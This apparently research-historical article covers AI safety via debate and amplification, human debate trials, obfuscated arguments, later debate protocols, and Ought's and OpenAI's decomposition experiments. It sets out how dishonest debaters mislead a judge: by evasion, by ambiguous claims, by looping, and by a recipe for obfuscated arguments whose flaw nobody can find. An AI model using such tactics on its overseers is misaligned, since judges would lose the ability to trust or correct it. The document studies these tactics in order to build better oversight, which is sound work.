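With four pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy by 37 percentage points when the liar had to name a digit in advance, but by less than 12 when any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar. The committed liar also had an advantage, because the researchers played a separate game for each of the nine false digits and counted the image as a loss for the honest debater if any of the lies succeeded.

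When a lying debater won, it had usually claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The researchers suspected this was because their rules let debaters reveal only bright pixels, so an honest debater could not refute an 8 by pointing to a dark spot where its stroke should have been.

A search program played both sides, trying 10,000 continuations before each move and using the judge's own network to see which ones worked. This is evidence that honesty has an advantage in this game when both sides play well, but not that training would produce such players. The experiment compared debate with random pixels rather than with a single adviser who chooses all the pixels, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from having an opponent.

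The experiment is even weaker evidence about how debate would work with human judges. Its judge had no prior opinions that debaters could flatter, read no sentences it could misunderstand, and saw only genuine evidence. In a debate about a transit plan, almost any statement could be false, and the judge might already favour one bus route. The debaters' only advantage over the judge was that they knew more, whereas the method is meant for debaters that can also reason better.

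### Debate and amplification compared

Irving described debate as a version of amplification. Both methods use the same kind of tree, in which a question branches into smaller questions and ends in facts that a person can check. For example, a question about a transit plan branches into questions about cost, ridership and risk.

| | Amplification | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Who splits the question | A person, or a model that imitates one | The debaters |
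| Options at each step | Perhaps 2 to 10 subquestions | Any statement a debater can make |
| What training covers | Many separate nodes of the tree | One path down the tree per debate |
| What the feedback is about | Each step | The whole exchange |
| Simplest form of training | Imitating answers | Reinforcement learning from wins and losses |

Amplification trains the model on many small steps, and its designers hope the model generalises to the rest of the tree. In debate, the opponent picks the answer most likely to be wrong, say the ridership figure, and then the weakest table behind it. If a strong opponent who was free to challenge any branch finds no error, the judge has some reason to trust the branches the debate did not examine.

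Christiano thought this choice of path was debate's main advantage. An error deep in the tree may never come up while a model trains by amplification, but a debater trained to win will steer towards it. In the discussion of the OpenAI paper, he wrote that this had been his main argument for debate in 2015.

Debate can also reach an answer in fewer steps. If a person can compare only two destinations at a time, an amplification tree needs about ten layers to find the best of a thousand. A debate needs two statements, because if Alice names any destination but the best, Bob can name a better one and win. This again assumes that Bob knows all thousand.

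Amplification seems safer in one respect, because its simplest form uses supervised training, which doesn't reward the model for being persuasive. Irving acknowledged in the same discussion that this made amplification seem less adversarial, but said that neither he nor Christiano wanted to rely heavily on this difference. If amplification were safe only because of how it was trained, they could no longer argue that every model with a perfect score on its training objective would be safe. Irving also made this point in his 2019 talk, saying that pure supervised learning stays closer to the human but may not be enough.

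Christiano also had practical doubts about imitation. Copying an expert exactly is usually harder than doing the expert's task, and an inexact copy may lose whatever made the original good. For example, a robot that roughly imitates the movement of picking up a glass may not pick up the glass. He expected to add reinforcement learning, so that the model would offer two answers and a person would choose between them after asking it subquestions, which is close to a debate. Irving concluded in 2018 that it was too early to tell amplification and debate apart in practice.

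### Reasons given at the time

In his 2019 interview with the Future of Life Institute, Irving argued for debate mainly because it might be "cognitively kinder" to people than amplification, which requires them to think of every relevant subquestion. He described a group of well-meaning employers who assess a job applicant step by step while racial bias affects their answers, because nobody thinks to ask whether the applicant's name is influencing them. A debater could raise that question for them. For amplification, Irving expected people to need a lot of training before they could split questions completely and reliably, and he was not confident that training would be enough.

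Christiano and Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought were more hopeful about amplification. They thought a person could start with a more general question, such as how to choose a holiday destination. Irving preferred to have people compare Bali with Alaska directly, because he expected simpler reasoning to produce better judgments.

His other argument was that a safety method in the form of a two-player zero-sum game, with both sides seeing everything, could benefit from progress in machine learning. Researchers had good algorithms for such games and much worse ones for games with more players or hidden information. But in March 2019 Irving said that OpenAI's work with language models was still at "zero step" or "one step" debate, in which a single model answers a question and a person judges the answer.

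### People in place of machines

The other half of the problem was the human judge. Irving and Askell (2019) argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that researchers could study the judge without waiting for better AI. Two people who know a subject would debate in place of the AIs, one of them would have to lie, and a layperson would judge. The experiment would be pure social science, and would test whether honesty is the winning strategy for a given judge and type of question.

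In "AI safety via debate" (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei expected debate to magnify a judge's strengths or prejudices. A judge who could follow an argument and give up a mistaken belief would reach conclusions far beyond their unaided ability, while a prejudiced judge would encourage debaters to exploit the prejudice. They suspected a threshold between these outcomes but did not know which side of it people were on.

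A useful test question has to meet several conditions. The experimenters must know the right answer, the wrong one must sound plausible, and the debaters must know more than the judge. The full argument should be too long to fit in the debate, because otherwise one debater could write it out, but the judge still needs some facts to check. The liar's manner should not reveal the lie. OpenAI staff had informally played a game in which two people argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each can reveal one pixel. The honest player usually won, but Irving and Askell were wary of drawing strong conclusions from this. A judge could ask both players to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds, and a human liar would struggle to invent them that quickly, but an AI might not.

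They also tried a few debates between experts in theoretical computer science. In one, even the layperson who had watched it believed the liar, because the honest debater never noticed a misunderstanding about the question. In the next debate, on how fast quantum computers can solve a certain logic problem, they let a judge ask questions throughout. That judge and several others who read the transcript afterwards all identified the honest debater. Two debates are weak evidence, but in a later interview with Filan (2022), *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, Irving said that having the judge stay silent until the end, as in the original proposal, was obviously a mistake.

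Irving and Askell thought that a negative result from experiments with human debaters might be easier to believe than a positive one. They expected supervision to become harder as AI improves, so a method that fails with people is unlikely to work with stronger debaters. A success could mean only that the human debaters were bad at lying. The experiments could therefore show early on that debate does not work, though a failure might also come from a poor format that researchers could improve.

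### The logistics, and who worked on what

The case for experiments with people applies to amplification too. Irving and Askell cited Ought's work as an example, and said they concentrated on debate only to treat one method in depth. Barnes told Filan in 2021 that one reason to prefer debate is that it needs fewer people. Each participant in an amplification tree should know only their own small part of the problem. Someone who has already worked on one part carries that knowledge to the next, so a tree with 30 nodes needs 30 different people, while a debate about the same question needs two debaters and a judge.

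This point is about cost and does not make debate any more likely to work. It also comes from a later account, by someone who had by then stopped working on debate. The sources from 2018 and 2019 do not give this reason, and instead emphasise the help that debaters give the judge and the success of self-play. In 2022 Irving added that he, Christiano and Amodei had taken thought experiments and toy models as far as they could, and needed to try their methods in real language to resolve the main uncertainties.

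By the second half of 2019, Christiano himself was working on debate. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, lists Christiano, Barnes, Irving and Long Ouyang as the main researchers on a project in which people debated physics problems. A reader who commented on *Resources for AI Alignment Cartography*, a reading list from 2020, had the impression that Christiano's team worked mostly on debate rather than amplification, even though less had been written about debate. This is only one outsider's view, but it fits the list of researchers. Christiano and his colleagues still described the project as closely related to amplification, and did not cite any failed amplification experiment as a reason for it.

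## Human debate trials and the problem of obfuscated arguments, 2019 to 2020

An OpenAI team named "Reflection-Humans" ran the physics debates in the second half of 2019. Barnes and colleagues compare the team's problem to that of a layperson who hires a physicist. If the physicist's pay depends on how good the answers look, the layperson should expect lazy and incorrect answers. The team wanted rules that would reward honest answers more than dishonest ones, first for human experts and later for AI systems.

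### Physics questions and a 90% target

The team took its questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. In one, an ice cube containing a large air bubble floats in water, and the reader has to say whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. It stays the same, because the floating ice displaces its own weight in water. As Irving and Askell had proposed, two people who understood the subject debated in front of a layperson, with one defending a clearly worse answer.

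In the early trials, the debaters took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters, and workers on the online platform Mechanical Turk judged the transcripts. The workers hurried, so the team switched to better judges who could question the debaters. The debates still did not work reliably, even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

The team then changed its measure of success from whether debate gave judges a statistical advantage over reading a single explanation to whether they chose the right answer more than 90% of the time. It set this higher target because judges should almost always find the right answer if honesty has the systematic advantage that theory predicts. Judges had at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. The team now tested its rules mostly in-house. If a set of rules seemed to work, the team planned to test it with harder questions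 and more devious arguments. When a set failed, the researchers isolated the problem and wrote a new rule.

### Evasion, ambiguity and looping

In free-form debates, dishonest debaters often avoided the weak part of their case by ignoring questions, pretending not to understand them, or asking new ones to regain control of the conversation. The team responded with structured debate. In each round, both debaters support their position with two to four short claims and then object to each other's claims. The next round deals with just one disputed objection. To be cautious, the team let the dishonest debater choose it. After several rounds the dispute narrows to a small claim, and whoever wins the argument about that claim wins the debate.

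Short claims turned out to be ambiguous. In a debate about an iceberg with air trapped inside it, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so water spills over the side of the tub. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase as it sinks lower, but this does not make the water spill. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase in displacement would make the water spill, but there is no increase. The debater could switch between these meanings depending on which half of the argument the opponent attacked, and explaining the trick took more text than the rules allowed.

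The remedy was cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it cannot tailor its answer. If it consistently says that "the iceberg" means the ice alone, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If its answers vary, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

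Because human debaters cannot be copied as AI debaters can, they went back to the original statement when an answer surprised their opponent and replayed the debate from there. In another version, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered instead. In theory, cross-examination extends the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, where solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check.

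Debates could also go round in circles. When the rules picked a debater at random to choose the next topic, a dishonest debater could return to the same question every time, so that the debate never reached a claim the judge could settle. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, a report from December 2020, describe a fix they named recursion payments. A debater has to give up a small part of their score to choose the next topic, and the debate ends when neither is willing to pay. The same report lists several smaller repairs:

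| Problem | Repair |
|---|---|
| Each claim is true, but together they mislead | Debaters may argue about whether the claims support the answer |
| It is unclear what counts as a true claim | The judge compares two answers to the same question |
| Answers depend on each other | Debaters give probabilities that take earlier answers into account |
| The original question is unclear | Someone who cannot see the debate explains what it means |
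| Online judges are careless | Judges must first pass a test of critical reasoning |

The team also had to change the scoring. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the dishonest debater puts it at 99.99%. If the debater whose forecast is closer to the actual outcome wins, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead scored debaters by the logarithm of the probability they had given to the actual outcome. Compared with an honest forecast of 98%, the exaggeration then gains about 0.02 points when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false, so the honest debater scores higher on average.

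### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

These repairs left one problem unsolved. During the 2019 trials, Beth Barnes played both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, both jets must reach equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used the Bernoulli principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one jet would go farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but could not find the mistake. The rules treated an argument as correct if the opponent could not point to a flaw.

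Barnes and Christiano later called this an obfuscated argument, a long false argument whose flaw neither debater can find, though both know the conclusion is wrong. They credit Irving and others with raising the general problem years earlier. Their new finding was that people debating in ordinary language could often create it on purpose.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The question is whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater runs a quick test that shows such factors exist without finding them, then proves that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks some number *X* and claims both that no such factor is below *X* and that none is above it.

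At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater does not know which. A debater who could always find the false claim could factor the number by repeatedly narrowing the range, and nobody knows a practical way to do that with ordinary computers. The dishonest debater can likewise insist that some step of the honest proof must be wrong without saying which. Every step the judge checks in the honest proof is correct, and so is almost every step the judge checks in the dishonest argument.

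Suppose that a false argument has 1,024 steps and a single flaw. The debaters split it in half ten times until one step is left, and the honest debater has to guess each time which half contains the flaw. The chance of reaching it is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \frac{1}{1024} \approx 0.1\%$$

It would take about 710 such debates to have an even chance of finding the flaw, and by then the judge could have checked most of the argument step by step. The danger is smaller for an argument that fails only if many of its steps are wrong. With 100 flaws among the 1,024 steps, a random guess finds one almost 10% of the time.

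### How to build one

The RSA example is easy to spot because the honest proof and the dishonest search look very different. The honest debater could explain that a mistake in the proof would be easy to find, but a missing factor would not. Barnes and Christiano therefore doubted that this trick would defeat a debate. They worried more about a general method for producing less suspicious arguments.

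The clearest example of an obfuscated argument comes from formal logic. To defend a false claim *F*, the dishonest debater picks an unrelated claim *A* that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". If *A* is true, the second assertion is false. If *A* is false, the first assertion is false and the second counts as true by the rules of logic. Exactly one assertion is false either way, but nobody can tell which without knowing whether *A* is true. The debater then uses another uncertain claim *B* to defend "*A*", asserting "*B* implies *A*" and "if *B* implies *A*, then *A*". The debater can defend the other original assertion in the same way. This gives four assertions, exactly one of which is false, and each further round doubles their number. Ten rounds produce an argument like the one in the calculation.

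The debater looks for a subclaim that would probably be true if their answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if their answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest expert would say, and it must be substantial enough to help the debater's case if it is false. The debater argues for it, then repeats the process. After many rounds, they are either defending something true or have collected enough false assumptions to prove almost anything. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this strategy was possible for every physics question they had been studying.

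Judges cannot distrust arguments just for being long, because honest ones can be long too. Barnes and Christiano partly mapped out two honest arguments as trees of claims, and less than half of each tree contained about 30 claims. A judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater. If a judge were 99% sure of each of 30 independent claims, they should be only 74% sure that all of them were true.

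The honest debater could object that an argument looks contrived, but experts often learn to tell clean approaches from messy ones by solving many similar problems, and a layperson cannot check that experience. Barnes and Christiano thought that experts could answer many questions with 90% confidence, but could write an argument justifying that confidence to a layperson for far fewer of them.

### What it meant for debate and amplification

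The theorems about PSPACE and NEXP assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Researchers had hoped that real debaters would have learned shortcuts for navigating a vast argument and showing the judge only the parts that mattered. Barnes and Christiano now considered this too optimistic. They concluded that if debaters can only do computations of polynomial length, a judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA.

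MA is a version of NP in which the checker may use random numbers. For problems in MA, someone can write out the whole argument at manageable length and have it checked. Debate would then be little more powerful than that. A reader suggested having both debaters write out their full arguments and quote each other's contradictions. Barnes replied that this was close to how she imagined debate working in practice, but that it could not handle problems beyond MA. Debate might still help people verify arguments too long for them to check alone, provided those arguments were short compared with the computation spent on training.

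Amplification faces a similar difficulty. Barnes explained that a person might split a question into subquestions that the model cannot answer. The resulting tree of subquestions can look just like a good one, and the only way to tell them apart may be to work through the whole tree. She planned a separate post on this, but a later reader could not find it.

Barnes and Christiano thought researchers could look for either a restricted class of arguments in which debaters reliably find flaws, or ways to trust what models learn from data without verifying it through argument. Christiano's group was already exploring the second option.

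### How strong the evidence was

Barnes and Christiano were cautious in the 2020 report, writing that obfuscated arguments "might be an important quantitative limitation" for both methods and that debaters "may not" be able to find flaws in large arguments. Their examples came from people trying to break debate, and they did not measure how often such arguments would fool a judge or defeat an honest expert. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in the dishonest arguments, Barnes answered that they had not done so systematically. She added that people might be worse than machine learning models at this kind of dishonesty, so human trials could understate the danger.

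In 2025, Barnes was less sure that the recipe was general. Commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a blog post by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), she found it plausible that the recipe would not work for arbitrary claims, given fairly weak assumptions about how debaters' knowledge is organised. The honest debaters in her trials might also have used the wrong tactics. Relying more on independent lines of evidence could perhaps have kept any single mistake from ruining their case. Irving replied that later experiments had been too small or too weak to detect the problem. The trials revealed a serious gap in the case for debate, but they fall well short of a decisive negative result. They also don't show how much the problem contributed to researchers leaving the agenda.

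### Doubly-efficient debate

The first theoretical reply came from DeepMind. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) dropped the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. In their protocol, Alice carries out a task and writes down every step, predicting what a person would say wherever the task calls for human judgment. Bob reads the whole record and points to one step he believes is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

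If the task takes *T* steps, an honest debater needs only slightly more computation, on the order of *T* log *T*, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the task is. Alice records every step, so an honest Bob can find the false one himself, which prevents obfuscation.

The researchers extended this to judgments on which people disagree. In their example, an AI reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn and must decide whether one study has a clear methodological flaw. Alice predicts that three quarters of people would say it does. If Bob disputes this, several raters judge the study, and Alice loses if their verdicts differ too much from her forecast. This version works best when a small shift in human opinion cannot greatly change the final result. If the result can change up to *K* times as much as the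 opinions do, the number of human judgments grows with *K*². The researchers also checked a version of this theorem using the proof assistant Lean.

These guarantees assume that both debaters can accurately predict human judgments and that a person could, given enough time, check the whole record. The second assumption excludes much of what made debate attractive. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) considers an AI that has learned shortcuts no human can follow. Spelling out those shortcuts in steps people understand could make the record impossibly long. If doing so squared the number of steps, a million steps for the AI would become a trillion for a person.

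The obvious solution, spelling out only the steps that Bob disputes and then only the disputed parts of those steps, allows obfuscated arguments again because Bob may not know which step to dispute. The post proposes letting Bob test whether Alice can solve the kind of problem her argument relies on by giving her a related problem whose answer he already knows. For example, he could multiply two large primes and ask her to factor the product. This works in some cases but not in others.

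In May 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute published *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which still listed a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things a safety argument for debate would need.

### Prover-estimator debate

A month later, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed a protocol in which Bob does not have to find the flaw:

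1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, states how likely the subclaims are to be true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. That subclaim becomes the topic of the next round, and a person judges the last one.

Alice earns points if she correctly predicts the direction of Bob's error and loses points if she gets it wrong. The scoring compares Bob's estimates with his own earlier ones in the intermediate rounds, and with the human verdict in the last round.

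In the earlier example of a false argument with 1,024 steps, Bob says one half contains a flaw but he does not know which, and gives each half a 50% chance of being sound. To gain points, Alice has to say which half he has underestimated. She does not know where the flaw is either, so she is wrong as often as she is right and gains nothing on average. If Alice is instead honest and knows that all her subclaims are true, she can follow Bob's doubts from round to round until he has to change his mind or a person proves him wrong. The available points increase with every round, so this final win outweighs her earlier losses.

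Bob could still abuse the protocol by casting a little doubt on every step of a correct argument. The guarantee for an honest Alice therefore requires her argument to be stable. If each subclaim has a chance of at most ε of being different from what she says, the chance that her conclusion changes must satisfy

$$P(\text{conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

for some small number ρ. Suppose that Alice claims a drug works because most studies support it, and two thirds of them do. At least a sixth of all studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion depends on every one of 100 steps being correct, ρ is 100.

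Under the theorem, an honest Alice can win if she knows the answers to all her subclaims and her argument is stable. If she is dishonest, some Bob can defeat her on average with a comparable amount of computation, whether or not her argument is stable. An unstable argument therefore loses even when it is correct, which makes the protocol safe but limits its uses.

The second half is also weaker than it may sound. It holds only on average over many questions, not for each one, and the right strategy for Bob depends on Alice's. The proof shows that a sufficiently small program for Bob exists, but the procedure for constructing it requires the correct answers, so no one can run that procedure in practice. Bob's computation grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round. With ten subclaims, one factor in the bound is 2³⁰, or about a billion.

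The original proof contained an error in the definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and joined the paper as authors for the July 2026 version.

Barnes admired the mathematics but did not think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She thought the protocol did not solve the examples from 2020, where the difficulty was telling long, honest arguments from long, dishonest ones, and rejecting both was always safe. Irving agreed. Brown-Cohen and Irving had proved that stable arguments exist wherever there is enough independent evidence, but they left open how often real questions have such evidence and whether a judge could tell that it was independent.

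In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) made an early attempt to train language models with the protocol, but did not get far enough to answer this question. They used small models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The provers often produced incoherent subclaims, and the estimators barely improved. Guan and Hou did not consider these results a refutation, and they had not tested obfuscated arguments.

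### Protocols and limits from 2026

Some of the theory published in 2026 addresses problems other than obfuscation. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that a judge needs to read very little of a debate. For a computation with about a million logical operations, 23 bits are enough. The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so obfuscation does not arise.

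*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) replaced the two debaters with a single AI that proves its answer to the judge. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), this method requires a computation that everyone has specified in advance. It also requires either that the result survive errors in a small share of the human judgments or that the judgments follow a simple algebraic pattern.

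Li and colleagues revisited the class of problems that prover-estimator debate can handle. In their protocol, Alice splits her claim into subclaims and answers each one. Bob first checks whether her conclusion depends too heavily on a few of these answers, and if it does, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random for the next round, using probabilities that give him a good chance of picking one with an error. He only needs to understand the structure of her argument, not know which subclaim is false.

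For example, Alice might claim that 66 of 99 papers support her conclusion. If most of the papers do not, at least 17 of those 66 must be false examples, so Bob has about a one in four chance of picking one. If she claims that only 50 papers support her, a single error could reverse the majority, and Bob can reject the argument as too sensitive. When a debate has *d* rounds, he catches a false claim with a probability of at least

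$$\rho^{-d}$$

With five rounds of 99 papers each and ρ = 4, a single debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of exposing the error, although the full tree has about 9.5 billion endpoints. Repeating the debate a few thousand times would almost certainly expose it. Unlike in prover-estimator debate, the guarantee holds for every individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

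The problem remains unsolved for the argument with 1,024 steps. Both halves must be correct at each of the ten splits, so ρ is 2 and the same formula again gives Bob a guaranteed chance of 1 in 1,024, no better than guessing. Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can avoid this problem if it uses human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers. Even with an honest Bob to help, a checker would need more than 800 separate human judgments to be right about such an argument 90% of the time.

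Mathematical proofs have this structure, because one false step can invalidate them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and keep debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. This would not cover long chains of informal reasoning, in which every step matters but a computer can't check the steps.

Theorists were still working on debate in November 2026, when *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* appeared. Li and colleagues leave open whether Bob could use his ability to solve the same problems as Alice, and whether a protocol could use more than people's answers to questions. In classical complexity theory, a verifier is much more powerful when it can examine the code that makes a judgment, but nobody can read the code of a human judge.

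## Breaking tasks down with language models, and the departures from OpenAI, 2019 to 2021

OpenAI's toy tasks had left open how well people can split up difficult questions. Ought wanted to find out whether a group of people can solve a hard problem when each sees only a small piece of it. It called this idea factored cognition.

### Reading tests and relays

In late 2018, Ought held seven one-hour sessions online, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In all but one session, the group worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Participants usually had 90 seconds to answer a subquestion or split it further. Ought (2018) found that questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took the group at least one to two hours, so the participants finished only a few. Ought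 was confident that the participants could learn to answer such questions reliably with more practice and time. It regarded the sessions as a way to learn how to run such experiments, not yet as substantial evidence for or against decomposition.

Ought also tried a relay in which programmers took turns on a mathematical puzzle, each working for ten minutes and leaving notes for the next. The 98 people who signed up solved 4 of the 40 puzzles. In the discussion of *Solving math problems by relay*, one player recalled opening a ten-page document and sometimes spending the full ten minutes reading what others had tried. The same player made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. An organiser thought the relay was weak evidence about decomposition, because the choice of puzzles, the teams or the software could also explain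 the failures. Some players could not have solved the puzzles alone either.

### From producing answers to judging them

In March 2019, Ought switched from having people produce answers in pieces to having them evaluate answers in pieces. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that checking is often easier than producing, and that if an expert or a model can already give good answers, there is no need to recreate that ability through decomposition. Producing answers had also required enormous trees of subquestions. Ought also made the switch because an evaluation can serve directly as a reward in training, while a demonstration shows a model what to do but not how much worse a nearly right answer is.

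In the new experiments, a judge chose between two answers to a question about a music review, such as what the critic thought of an album. The judge could read at most 650 characters, too few to cover the whole review. Two experts had read all of it, and one tried to convince the judge of the wrong answer. The judge could ask up to six questions. For each question, a new judge chose between the experts' two replies in the same way, until a judge could decide without asking more questions. This resembles debate, except that no judge followed the whole argument.

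By October 2019, more than 60 people were spending over 150 hours a week on these experiments, but Ought had not yet shown that judges could reliably find the honest answer. In one case, 22 people had worked on a single question for over two months, across 195 separate assignments, without reaching a verdict. Ought then let the two experts agree on one branch to explore and accept each other's answers on the rest, which brought the game even closer to debate. Ought had also hoped that participants would discover good questioning strategies by playing, but many of their strategies depended on the rules of the game or on the music reviews, so it decided to develop strategies itself.

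### Forty-nine arguments about films

Ought's next experiment was simpler and easier to measure. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that they considered at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Other participants each saw a single step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. Ought (2020) collected 2,722 such judgments and analysed 49 arguments.

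An argument passed only if every step passed. A mistaken judgment on one step could therefore cause an honest argument to fail, so Ought had at least four people judge each step and combined their estimates.

When participants saw only the claim, this procedure classified 55% of claims correctly. One layer of evidence raised accuracy to 65%, and two layers to 69%. These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because Ought chose the cut-off for each version after seeing the data. With another plausible cut-off, accuracy for two layers fell to 59%, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. Ought could not show that two layers worked better than one, although the case for decomposition depends on deeper trees being able to settle harder questions.

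The mistakes often came from missing context. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The judges saw quotations in which Ebert called the characters "kids" and "brats", but he meant immature adults. Several details in the review made this clear, but the opposing expert could not fit them into a 200-character quotation. Ought suggested larger trees and rebuttals in the experts' own words. It also warned that its own staff had written the claims and knew the experiment's purpose.

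In *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, Evans (2020) presented the experiments as a way to learn whether amplification, debate and related methods were viable. In the post's only comment, Wei Dai wrote that the results did not seem very conclusive. He asked why no further experiments had followed and what that implied for methods based on decomposition.

### Why Ought built Elicit

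Ought had ended the evaluation experiments in late 2019 and gone on to build Elicit, a tool for forecasters. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) still described factored cognition and debate as "yet unproven approaches", and presented forecasting as a place to test them. Ought then found that forecasters needed good research more than forecasting software. By December 2020 it was testing a research assistant based on GPT-3, OpenAI's language model.

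In a question-and-answer session in August 2022, Ought gave its reasons for working on a product. Choosing a task for the earlier experiments had been about as hard as designing the method. When an experiment failed, the researchers could not tell whether they had picked a bad task or decomposition did not work. Real users would show them which tasks mattered. The researchers also liked building things. They acknowledged that what users wanted might teach them nothing about alignment.

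Elicit still relied on decomposition. It could split the question of whether a medical study was double-blind into whether the participants knew who had received the treatment and whether the researchers knew. The question about participants leads to whether there was a placebo, and then to whether a particular paragraph mentions one. Ought hoped that a system made of small steps would be easier to inspect than a model trained only on its final answers. In September 2022, it invited other alignment researchers to see its progress in decomposing reasoning with language models. By then it had given up its experiments with people. Success in those experiments could have supported decomposition, but failure would have proved little, because a few dozen people are a poor substitute for a tree of thousands.

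### Summarising whole books

OpenAI tested decomposition on a larger scale. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise entire novels. Checking such a summary directly is slow, because the labelers hired to give feedback needed more than 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to summarise it.

A simple program cuts the book into passages of about 600 tokens, or roughly 450 words. The model summarises each passage, then combines 10 to 13 of these summaries into a new one, and repeats this until a single summary is left. An average book has about 200 passages, whose summaries are combined into about 20, usually followed by two more rounds of combining. For continuity, the model also receives as many of its summaries of earlier parts of the book as fit in its input.

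Labelers gave feedback on summaries at every level. They first wrote examples for the model to imitate, then compared pairs of its summaries for RLHF. At the higher levels, they read the model's summaries instead of the book, so they could compare two summaries of several chapters within minutes. Comparing two summaries took about a third as long as writing one. In a test on single passages with a smaller model, comparisons became a better use of labelers' time than writing more once the model had learned from enough written examples.

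The labelers judged each summary only against the text the model had received. If a chapter summary named the wrong murderer, a summary of the whole novel could repeat the mistake and still receive the highest rating. Wu and colleagues would have liked labelers to check the original book where necessary, but decided against it because GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens at once and because it would have complicated both the software and the labelers' work.

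For the final evaluation, two labelers read each of 40 popular books from 2020, which were too recent to be in the model's training data. Each labeler wrote a summary and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6, and more than 15% received a 5. Human summaries sometimes received the same scores, but on average they were much better than the model's.

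### Lost context

The model's summaries often read like lists of events. It mixed up characters, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir left out his presidency. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that he wants to dance, but the model had only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. Ought's judges made the same kind of mistake about the activists.

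Some information gets lost because nobody knows at the time that it matters. A clue in a detective story may look too trivial for a chapter summary, and a character's growing resentment may show only in such details. In a small trial, the researchers partly remedied this by giving the model a reader's question along with the text at every step. They judged that 29 of 100 questions could be answered correctly from the result, compared with 10 of 100 from ordinary summaries. This suggests that part of the problem was splitting the book in a fixed way, regardless of what the reader wanted to know.

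Training on the upper levels was also disappointing. A model trained only on the opening passages of books, and on the first summary combining them, did about as well on whole books as one trained on every level. That is encouraging for amplification, which relies on a model generalising to parts of the tree it has not been trained on. But the final model trained on all levels was noticeably worse than the one before it. Labelers agreed less when the summaries were incoherent, so feedback near the top was less reliable. The less reliable feedback doesn't explain why more training made the model worse, and the researchers could not rule out a programming error or chance.

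Wu and colleagues described their method as a version of iterated amplification that splits the task in a fixed way and trains from the bottom of the tree upwards. It tested some parts of amplification that the earlier experiments had left out, and omitted others:

| | Toy tasks, 2018 | Ought's experiments, 2018–2020 | Book summaries, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Small computing problems | Exam questions, puzzles and reviews | Whole books |
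| Who splits the task | A program, later a model imitating it | People | A fixed program |
| Who combines the results | A program, later a model imitating it | People, or a fixed rule | A model trained on human feedback |
| Does one model learn to do the whole task directly? | Yes | No | No |

The last row is distillation, which makes repeated amplification possible. Wu and colleagues left it out because a single model would have had to read an entire book at once. They also chose a task that people can do themselves in about 13 hours. This let them measure the results, but it meant that the study dealt with a shortage of human time, not with work beyond human ability. It showed that people can use AI-generated summaries to train a model on a task they don't have time to check in full. How to split a task with no obvious pieces, such as designing a transit system, remained open.

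### Who left OpenAI

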